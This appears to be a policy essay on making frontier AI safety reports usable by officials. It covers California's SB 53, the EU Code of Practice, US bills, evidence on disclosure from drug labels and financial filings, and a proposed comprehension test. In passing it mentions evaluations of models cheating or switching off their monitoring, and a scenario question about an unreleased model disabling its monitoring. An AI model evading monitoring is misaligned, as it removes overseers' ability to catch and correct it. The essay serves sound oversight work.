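# Designing AI model safety reports that non-experts can use

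## What model safety reports contain and who has to act on them

In a model safety report, the company that trained an AI model (the developer), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, describes the model's risks, the results of tests for those risks, and the safeguards against them. Developers began publishing these reports voluntarily, mostly for other researchers. California and the European Union now require them by law, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The recipients, meaning the people and offices who must make decisions based on a report, now include emergency officials, attorneys general, legislators and procurement officers, few of whom have ever tested a model.

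The reports concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers instead use the amount of computing power used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, give the EU's threshold as 10^25, one-tenth of California's.

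The two jurisdictions also differ on which dangers count. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The European list, as Kodama and Chen describe it, also includes weapons and loss of control, but it adds harmful manipulation and covers cyber offence generally. A hacking campaign in which a criminal directs the model therefore falls within the European list but seems to fall outside the Californian one. As a result, officials in California and the EU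 can receive reports on the same model that cover different risks.

### How a test result becomes a statement about risk

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are exams with an answer key. In others, the model attempts a practical task, such as breaking into a dummy computer network, and testers record how far it gets. Testers also run trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. They also build scenarios to see whether the model will cheat or switch off its monitoring when it has the chance.

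The score depends a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. They can give the model better instructions, more time to reason, software tools, repeated attempts, or extra training, or they can test a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a release. Developers set their own thresholds, and SB 53 requires the larger ones to describe how they define and assess them, but the law does not set any for them to meet.

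Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model matches specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Its testers write 100 questions, and specialists answer 70 correctly on average. The model answers 58 correctly. The testers then let it search the scientific literature, give it several attempts at each question and remove its tendency to refuse, and its score rises to 74. Both scores are accurate, but only the second would trigger the extra safeguards.

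Even the 74 doesn't determine what the developer will write. The developer may argue that answering questions is easier than working at a bench, that its filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, and that it would notice and ban anyone who kept trying. Each claim has its own evidence, good or bad. Someone senior weighs them together, without a formula, and signs off on a sentence such as "risk is very low". Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk concluded that the risk was very low, though not wholly negligible, after a long argument that combined test results with judgements about what its models could plausibly do unnoticed. This may well be the best anyone can do at present. But a reader who wants to check the final sentence has to check the choice of test, the elicitation, the threshold and the safeguards, and the sentence contains no information about any of them.

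### Reports that developers publish by choice

The most familiar safety report is the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a new model. Anyone can read it, though some cards run past two hundred pages. A typical card covers the model's general abilities, tests of whether it can help with weapons or hacking, tests of honesty and sabotage, the safeguards, outside testers' findings, and the developer's decision under its own thresholds. The developer chooses the tests and the order, and can omit a result without saying so, except where the card also serves as a legally required report. A reader who doubts a claim can write to the company or publish a criticism. An official can do little more unless a law gives their office the power to act.

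A developer publishes a system card only when it releases a model, but some of the risk comes earlier, from unreleased models that its staff already use to write code and run experiments. The periodic company-wide risk report is meant to close that gap. The developer uses it to assess all its models at a given date, including unreleased ones, and to argue for an overall level of risk. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic committed to producing such a report every three to six months. The company decides what to redact from the public version, and, as with system cards, no regulator has to approve the report.

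### California: a public report and a confidential summary

SB 53 works largely by holding developers to their own promises. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, guards its models against theft and manages internal use. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

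Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can use a system card as the report if it contains all this information. The Act requires only summaries of the risk work and prescribes no length, layout, metric or minimum account of method. It encourages developers to match the best practice in the industry but doesn't require it.

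A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Act lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether an emergency official who can't understand one may show it to someone who can. The office can ask the developer questions, but the Act gives it no power to demand the tests behind a summary or to delay a release.

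Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules cover only text that a developer wrote and then removed, so they don't apply to tests it never wrote up.

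The ban on misleading statements is the most useful clause for anyone who suspects that a report is too flattering. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban isn't limited to the required reports, so it should also cover system cards and blog posts. A true statement could in principle violate the ban if it is misleading.

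In practice, a violation is hard to establish. The clause exempts any statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, and this defence is broad because experts disagree about what test results mean. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in that class. It also covers breaches of a framework, which critics accused OpenAI of committing with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

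### The Model Report in the European Union

European duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and developers mostly meet them through a code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that developers can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way, and Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the Commission warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

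Under the safety and security chapter, a developer files a Safety and Security Model Report with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must describe the model and document how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks. It must also justify the decision to go ahead and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer attaches any reports from outside evaluators and, for each relevant evaluation, at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. This is far more than a Californian summary contains. The random samples are especially valuable because the developer can't choose its best ones. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public may get a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially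 sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The code also addresses elicitation indirectly. It says evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model. This access may include the model's written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, and the code recommends that it last at least twenty business days before release. Independent external evaluators should also test each new frontier model, though Kodama and Chen note an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

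Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year, but the Commission has been able to since 2 August 2026. It may demand documents and information, run its own evaluations or appoint experts to run them, and require access to a model for that purpose. It may also call on a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The penalty for incomplete information sets a stricter standard for developers than anything in SB 53. The AI Office can also examine a model itself, which California's emergency officials cannot do.

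### New York, Illinois and Washington

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put California's SB 53 into practice, credits that law with inspiring the other two. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

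The federal government has no such statute. It has the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 and that centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board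 committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Several bills in Congress would turn AI developers' safety pledges into legal duties, but they differ on whether states could keep their own laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the July version would override state law on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's own summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. The SAFE AI Act would instead set a federal minimum that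 states could build on. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November but have not yet released the bill's text. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure.

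None of these is law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* belongs to the 119th Congress, and bills that have not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. For now, federal officials who want to know about a model's risks mostly read what the developer has published or turn to the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI. Who the centre answers to is also changing. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the centre's officials reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

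### The recipients and their decisions

Each recipient has one or two decisions to take. Few of them amount to asking whether the model is safe.

| Recipient | What reaches them | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Whether anything calls for a response now; whether to pass an incident report on |
| California Attorney General | Published reports and frameworks; employees' reports | Whether a misleading statement or a broken promise is clear enough to sue over |
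| California Department of Technology | Research and public evidence | Whether to recommend, each year from 2027, new definitions of who the law covers |
| EU AI Office | Model Reports; serious-incident reports | Whether the developer's justification holds; whether to demand more, test the model or call for restrictions |
| State and federal legislators | System cards; incident reports that officials forward; yearly totals | Whether existing law is enough; what to require next |
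| Procurement officers | System cards; the seller's answers to questions | Whether to buy the model; which uses to rule out |
| CAISSI | Published reports; whatever developers share | Which claims to test for itself; what to tell the rest of government |
| Developers' independent board committees | Internal reports and audit findings | Whether the company has kept its commitments; whether to press management for changes |

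A paragraph that helps one of these readers may not help another. An emergency official needs to know whether something could go wrong this month and who would notice first. An argument about virus research is little help to a procurement officer buying a model for, say, a benefits office. The Attorney General needs a specific sentence to compare with specific evidence. Procurement officers may be in the worst position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, argues that comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a safety gate for government purchases all rely on methods that do not yet exist.

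All these readers depend on the developer, which knows more than they do because it designed the tests, decided how hard to push the model and saw the runs left out of the report. Ziosi and colleagues present this as a deliberate bargain in which SB 53 relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify the claims. Government is gaining some of that expertise (one of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services), but verification so far lags well behind the trust placed in companies.

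The developer also gains from a favourable reading. If officials are reassured, the release goes ahead on schedule, the government contract stays open and nobody asks for another month of testing. This incentive can affect the text without anyone lying, because the people who choose the emphasis work for the company that benefits. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that lawmakers and the public lack "any meaningful insight" into the abilities of these models. That is too strong as a description of what developers publish, since a long system card contains a great deal of information. But a procurement officer who finds "risk is very low" on an early page, with two hundred more to read, still can't tell whether the testers stopped at 58 or went on to 74.

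## What makes a report usable, and how to test it

A safety report is usable if its reader locates the main finding, understands it and makes a better decision because of it. This depends on the reader, so nobody can tell whether a report is usable from the document alone.

A safety report rarely has one correct response, so a workable standard for a "better" decision is that it follows the evidence. Suppose the testers in the virus example stopped at 58 when more effort would have taken the model to 74. An official should react differently to their report than to one from testers who tried as hard as they could and still got 58. If both reports reassure her equally, she has gained nothing from either, however carefully she read them. An official who reads a sound report and rightly decides to do nothing has still used it well.

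The usual measures of a report don't test whether readers draw the right conclusion from it. Availability is the easiest to check, and disclosure laws mostly secure it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 as strong on the volume of disclosure but finds nothing in it to verify that readers understand what they get. Readability formulas typically estimate how much schooling a text demands from the length of its words and sentences, so a short sentence such as "Risk is very low" scores well whether or not readers interpret it correctly. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) cites an advertisement claiming that "Lipitor cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Any formula would pass that sentence too, but the risk over four years fell only from 2.8% to 1.5%, and patients and doctors who see such a figure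 without its baseline tend to overestimate the benefit.

Asking readers whether they feel informed doesn't work either. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 UK adults the same facts about a medical treatment, either as a table or as prose. People given the table answered 79.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for people given the prose. Yet the two groups felt about equally well informed (5.51 and 5.43 on a seven-point scale).

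### The case for disclosure, link by link

SB 53 and the voluntary publication of system cards rest on the same six-step argument. The information exists, the developer reports it, the recipient finds it, understands it and acts on it, and the developer then behaves more safely, or does so in advance because it expects scrutiny. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, all six would happen only 26% of the time.

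In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), argue that laws requiring disclosure regularly fail. They collected several hundred statutes that require lenders, doctors, dog breeders and others to inform people, and surveyed the research on whether the requirements work. They concluded that the requirements fail because success takes an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

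For AI, the first link may be the weakest. A developer can't report a result it never obtained, and SB 53 lets the developer choose which tests to run. A duty to report may prompt some testing, but it may also give a developer a reason not to look for problems.

People who have information often fail to pass it on. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of conversations between doctors and patients in which only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for complete informed decision-making. Most developers have a stronger motive to withhold information than most doctors do.

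Someone then has to look at the report. In another study they cite, roughly one person in 1,000 scrolled through the terms of an online contract, and those few spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged over 2,000 words. One website offered $1,000 in its licence agreement to any user who responded, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone did. These figures exaggerate the problem for officials, who read documents for a living, but officials still have to find the paragraph that matters in a 200-page card.

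The evidence on understanding is harder to dismiss. One research team tried to explain to patients how the way health plans pay doctors could create conflicts of interest, a topic no harder to explain than elicitation in AI testing. The researchers mailed the information, phoned the patients, repeated the points and quizzed them. Most patients still couldn't answer more than half of the questions correctly.

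Readers who understand a report may still not act on it. When some legislatures required disclosures about mastectomy, the use of less drastic surgery rose by only 6% to 13%, and the effect faded within a year. With AI reports, the obstacle is often legal rather than psychological. California's emergency officials, for example, can't delay a model's release.

As for the last link, one study found no measurable improvement in credit card interest rates after Congress made card issuers disclose their terms in 1988. But the critique seems least convincing here, because a company may change its conduct even if almost nobody reads what it discloses. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves allow that health-care providers might improve to win good ratings that few patients consult. A developer might likewise run a test because it would be embarrassed to admit that it hadn't.

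The critique is also mostly about consumers, who borrow money or face surgery once and without much help. Officials see these reports repeatedly and can ask colleagues and lawyers. A public system card has many readers, and any one of them can spot a flaw and tell the rest, though none can find the result of a test that nobody ran. Usability matters most for the confidential summaries that go to California's Office of Emergency Services, because they have far fewer readers.

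In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a critic complains that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, concedes more, accepting that disclosure often fails when lawmakers intend it to inform careful deliberation. But he rejects a presumption against all disclosure and calls for rigorous testing of which disclosures work. He also describes a second kind, which appeals to readers' quick intuitions to push them in a chosen direction. This kind has little place in a safety report because the developer would choose the direction.

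In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advise policymakers to decide which problems need real regulation and what would help.

That is fair, but a regulator with the power to test or restrict models will still have to read something before using that power.

### Drug boxes and fund summaries

Schwartz and Woloshin, researchers at Dartmouth, designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without a drug. In 2009, with their colleague Welch, they published two randomised trials of it. In the first, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either the standard small-print summary or a facts box in its place. With the box, 68% chose the objectively better drug, compared with 31% without it. The second trial used heart drugs. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of the box group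 and 9% of the control group correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, and 65% of the control group overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

In a later trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin added a brief explanation that a drug can improve a stand-in measure, such as cholesterol, without being proven to prevent heart attacks. The share who chose the drug proven to reduce heart attacks rose from 59% to 71%. This trial is even more relevant to AI than the earlier one because an evaluation score is also a stand-in for what people could do with the model outside the test.

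A shorter document for investors had much less effect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed a summary prospectus of two to four pages to replace a fund document that could run to hundreds of pages. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested the summary on 186 Harvard administrative and technical staff. Each divided one hypothetical $100,000 portfolio among four share funds and another among four bond funds. A third of them received the full prospectuses, a third received only the summaries, and a third received the summaries and could ask for the full documents, which very few did. The researchers paid them according to how their chosen funds then performed, about $100 each on average.

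People with the summaries took 22.5 minutes instead of 31.2. They were no more confident in their choices, which showed no statistically significant difference in fees or past returns. Both groups also made the same expensive mistake. Half the participants were investing for only one month, so they should have avoided funds with loads, which are commissions for buying or selling. They chose funds with average loads of 3%, two percentage points above the cheapest available. Paying an extra 2% makes sense only if the fund outperforms by that much within the month, a pace of roughly 27% a year.

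The most important difference between the two cases is that the drug box gave readers new information. The ordinary advertisements gave no figures for how well the drugs worked, while the summary prospectus repeated facts that investors could already find in the funds' existing documents. Research by Brick's team supports this reading. A table improved comprehension by ten percentage points over prose with the same content, but it barely changed decisions. Of those who read the table, 63.4% would recommend the treatment to a relative, compared with 61.3% of those who read the prose. The researchers had chosen treatments with no clear best answer, so this result doesn't mean the table failed. Similarly, in a trial described in the University of Pittsburgh's *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version*, patients found a handout that put numbers on a drug's risks and benefits more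 informative than a succinct official one that didn't.

The investors also had to do more work than readers of the drug box, who could see the answer in the table. They had to combine each fund's load with their own one-month horizon and compare four documents. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, report that labels on over-the-counter medicines similarly communicate poorly when readers must put several pieces of information together. Some of the gap may come from how the studies were designed, since Beshears and colleagues tied payment to real returns and the heartburn trial asked about a hypothetical choice.

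A shorter safety report that repeats "risk is very low" would therefore probably save an official nine minutes without changing her decision. To change it, the developer would have to add the score after full elicitation (74) and put it next to the threshold (70).

### How the FDA tests a label

American law requires the label of an over-the-counter medicine to use terms that ordinary people are likely to read and understand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires manufacturers to show by experiment that people understand the label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes the recommended method for these experiments.

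1. The manufacturer decides in advance which messages matter most, such as who must not take the drug, and sets a target for the share of readers who must understand each one. The target reflects the clinical harm a misunderstanding could cause.
2. It recruits a broad sample with few exclusions and enough people of low literacy to analyse separately. It measures their literacy directly, because years of schooling are a poor guide.
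3. It writes questions that make people apply the label. One example has a pregnant woman, Sally, who wants to take the drug: is that okay or not okay? An open question follows, because half of those who guess will be right.
4. It pretests the questions and removes any that lead the reader or teach the answer to a later one.
5. Participants answer with the label in front of them, and the interviewer records their exact words. If they get something wrong, the interviewer asks why.
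6. The message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers lies above the target. If several messages are essential, all must pass.

The manufacturer uses the wrong answers to decide what to rewrite, and may go through several rounds of testing and revision. The FDA warns that the results don't predict what people will do with the drug at home, which has to be tested in a separate study of actual use.

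### The same test for a safety report

A test of a safety report would need a separate sample for each kind of recipient, because each kind makes different decisions. California's emergency office has too few qualified staff for a sample, but their counterparts in other states and counties could stand in. Sixty people would be a reasonable start. Participants should have the report at hand and a realistic time limit, perhaps half an hour. The questions might look like these, which use the invented virus example and other invented details.

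| Reader | Scenario question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency official | Staff use an unreleased model to run experiments. If it switched off its monitoring tonight, who would notice first? | The team the developer names, or "the report doesn't say" |
| State attorney | The developer promised extra safeguards at a score of 70. Did any result reach that level? | Yes, 74, once testers allowed searches and repeated attempts |
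| Procurement officer | Your benefits office wants the model to draft decision letters. Did anyone test it for that? | No; the tests covered weapons, hacking and sabotage |
| Legislative aide | Which of the developer's conclusions did an outsider check? | Only the one on hacking |

With a target of 80% and sixty readers, 55 would have to answer a question correctly for the whole confidence interval to be above the target. This is demanding but fair, because a question that 95% of such officials could answer would pass about nine times in ten. A regulator might set a higher target where a misreading could delay an emergency response. The regulator should also write the questions, since a developer would be tempted to choose those its report answers best.

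One part of the FDA's method doesn't carry over. The agency reviews a drug label's claims, so a reader who understands the label has probably learned something true. Most safety reports get no such review, so an official could understand a flattering one perfectly and still be wrong. The test should therefore include two versions of the report with the same reassuring conclusion, one based on thorough elicitation and the other on testing that stopped early. Each official would read one version, assigned at random, and say what they would do next. If officials who read the version with weaker evidence don't ask for more testing noticeably more often than the others, the report has failed, even if everyone got full marks on comprehension.

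Nobody appears to have published a test like this of a system card. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes fairly close.

Its researchers compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI use with a longer report, using responses from 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Compliance experts gave the card 69 and the report 58 on a standard usability scale, and 58% of them preferred the card, though some participants found it too simple for complex decisions. These ratings record readers' impressions, which Brick's team found reveal little about understanding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a summary view of test results for regulators and other non-technical readers. The evidence for it comes from interviews, in which one participant called the time saved "huge". The shorter prospectus also saved time. In an earlier study, *Interactive Model Cards*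 (2022), every participant doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it, but nobody seems to have checked whether they were right.

### Why officials can't simply leave it to experts

Officials could avoid much of this trouble by asking an expert, and for some questions they should. An emergency official can't judge whether testers gave a model the right software tools, however well the report is laid out.

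But experts also depend on documents. Doctors are supposed to interpret the technical evidence on prescription drugs for their patients, and Schwartz and Woloshin show that drug labels can omit information doctors need. Manufacturers write the labels and the FDA approves them. The label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that an unapproved higher dose damages the kidneys, but left out that deaths in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose, so even a trained doctor could not have learned this from the label. The FDA's own reviews contain the trial data, but they typically run to hundreds of pages and are so badly organised that few doctors could use them.

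The official also remains responsible for the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that whoever decides on deployment needs to understand the decision, the system in its setting and the reasons for thinking it safe enough, and asks whether that understanding could be assessed. Regulators seem to need this understanding too, because experts disagree about what test results mean, many of them work for developers, and an official who understands nothing can't choose between them or tell when to consult one.

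So the test should give officials credit for asking for help, but only if they ask for the right help. The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer will pick it because it sounds respectable. Officials would pick "consult an expert" for the same reason. A passing answer would name the specific doubt by proposing to ask someone outside the company whether the model would still have scored 58 with a search engine and several attempts.

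## How more disclosure can inform less

Readers are overloaded when adding information makes them less likely to find or use what matters. An official who misses a result that would raise a specific doubt can't take that doubt to an outside expert. People who call a safety report "too long" may mean that it has too many pages, that it is difficult or repetitive, or that its important results are hard to find.

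The virus example, in which the model scored 58 at first and 74 with fuller testing, shows how they differ. If the 74 appears under a clear heading on page 31 of a 300-page report, the only obstacle to finding it is the report's length. An official with half an hour may miss it but would find it given a free day.

Even a one-page report can be hard to understand. A developer might write that "pass@5 for the helpful-only checkpoint was 0.74", meaning that a version of the model trained not to refuse answered 74% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts. The sentence is accurate, but few emergency officials could use it.

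Repetition makes readers less attentive. If a developer states eight times that risk is very low and qualifies the claim only the ninth time, many readers will be skimming when they reach the qualification. Developers can also repeat themselves across reports by reusing old text.

Burial means placing an important fact where few readers will see it, for example by putting the 58 in the summary and the 74 in a footnote to an appendix table. A developer can do this even in a ten-page report, so halving a report's length won't necessarily prevent it. Rewriting the report in plain English would still leave the 74 in the appendix.

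### Why cautious and evasive writers both add text

A lawyer who reviews a draft safety report has little reason to cut anything, because unnecessary text is less risky than a missing caveat. A caveat might help if a regulator calls the report misleading or incomplete, and its absence might become the regulator's best evidence.

American companies have faced this incentive for decades. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), a study of company filings, says that most shareholder class actions over disclosure claim that a company left out bad news. It also cites work by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits revise their cautionary language more, but don't remove the old warnings when the risk falls.

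A developer can also hide a result by adding text. It can put the 74 after fifty pages of coding scores and later say, truthfully, that it disclosed the figure. There is some evidence that company managers do this. *The information content of 10-K file size change* finds that when the electronic files of companies' annual reports grow, the growth that business fundamentals can't explain helps predict later stock returns. This is broadly consistent with managers using extra text to obscure bad news, though stock returns are weak evidence of motives.

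So an official can't infer much from length alone. A nervous lawyer and an evasive executive could produce much the same 300 pages.

### Twenty years of annual reports

The best evidence on overload comes from the 10-K, the annual report that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies. The median length rose from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013.

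They measured difficulty with the Fog index, a readability formula that adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. By this measure, the median report took about 21 years of schooling to understand. To measure repetition within a report, they counted the words in sentences that appeared more than once, word for word. The median count rose from 800 to almost 3,300, faster than the reports grew in length. They also found that, in the median report, 67% of the text was in sentences containing an eight-word phrase reused from the company's previous report.

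To find out what companies had added, the researchers used software that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for most of the growth: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors. The growth in all three followed new accounting or SEC rules. Each topic grew by more than 2,000 words at the median company, while no other grew by as much as 600.

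The upward trend remained when the researchers controlled for litigation risk and for companies' size and complexity, so fear of lawsuits does not fully explain it. But caution may still affect how companies respond to a rule. Companies to which a new requirement hardly applied often wrote generic, repetitive text about it anyway, and few other topics got shorter. If AI developers behave similarly, each new item that a legislature requires in safety reports will lengthen every report, including those where the item is irrelevant.

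Dyer and colleagues describe a trend but don't test whether readers ended up worse informed. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a high-level study.

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, come closer to testing the effect on readers. They used every annual report filed since 1994, more than 66,000 according to Quartz's *The fatter a company's annual report, the shakier its stock price*. They argue that the Fog index works badly on business writing because it counts words such as "company", "operations" and "management" as complex, although investors understand them easily. They found that file size was a better measure of readability. After a company filed a larger report, its share price was more volatile, and analysts disagreed more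 about its earnings and forecast them less accurately.

Complicated companies write longer reports and are also harder to predict, which may explain the result. Loughran and McDonald controlled for other variables and concluded that complexity alone doesn't explain it. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), they suggested that researchers measure complexity instead of readability, so the two seem hard to separate. File size is a reasonable warning sign that a report is hard to use, but it doesn't prove that cutting the report would help.

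### The changes that investors missed

None of these measures shows whether important information is buried. *Lazy Prices* comes closest, and its main example is Baxter International, a medical products company. In its annual report for 2008, Baxter wrote that "additional charges" for its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In the next report, filed on 23 February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned recalls 50% more often. The share price barely moved for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% over about two weeks.

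Anyone can find one such case with hindsight, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in all American public companies from 1995 to 2014. They compared each annual and quarterly report with the one the company had filed a year earlier and scored how similar the wording was. Every month they sorted the companies into five groups by score. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most.

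This strategy beat standard benchmarks by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, or up to 7% a year. When the researchers used only changes in the section on risk factors, the figure rose to 1.88 points a month, the largest of their many estimates. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Yet share prices did not measurably react when companies filed the reports, and fell only as the bad news came out in other ways.

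The new wording in Baxter's report is easy to understand, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason investors missed these warnings. The wording was hard to notice because so much of the text around it was old. Few people were looking, either. Cohen and colleagues cite a count showing that the average annual report was downloaded only 28 times from the SEC's website immediately after filing, although investors can also get reports elsewhere. The later price falls were smaller when more readers downloaded the current and previous reports together, presumably to compare them. Investors also reacted more promptly when the company pointed out a change with a phrase such as "compared to last year".

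In the study of file sizes, changes in the wording of the risk section told readers a good deal about later returns, but growth in its word count did not predict them at all. An official with little time would probably learn more from a marked-up comparison with the developer's previous report than from the new report on its own.

### Warnings on drug labels

Drug companies also have reason to list everything. In 2006 the FDA issued guidelines to discourage "exhaustive lists of every reported adverse event, no matter how infrequent or minor". Duke, Friedlin and Ryan tested whether the guidelines had worked. According to Psychiatric News, they collected every drug label on the federal website DailyMed on 17 December 2009 and wrote software to extract the adverse events listed on each one. They found that labels had grown more complex since the guidelines, according to the medical blog Better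 Health.

Newer drugs go through stricter trials and closer monitoring than older ones, and widely prescribed drugs generate more reports of side effects. A long list of side effects may therefore show that a drug is well studied rather than dangerous. AI safety reports have the same problem. A developer that runs 200 tests will usually have more failures to report than one that runs 20, so an official who counts failures will trust the developer that tested less.

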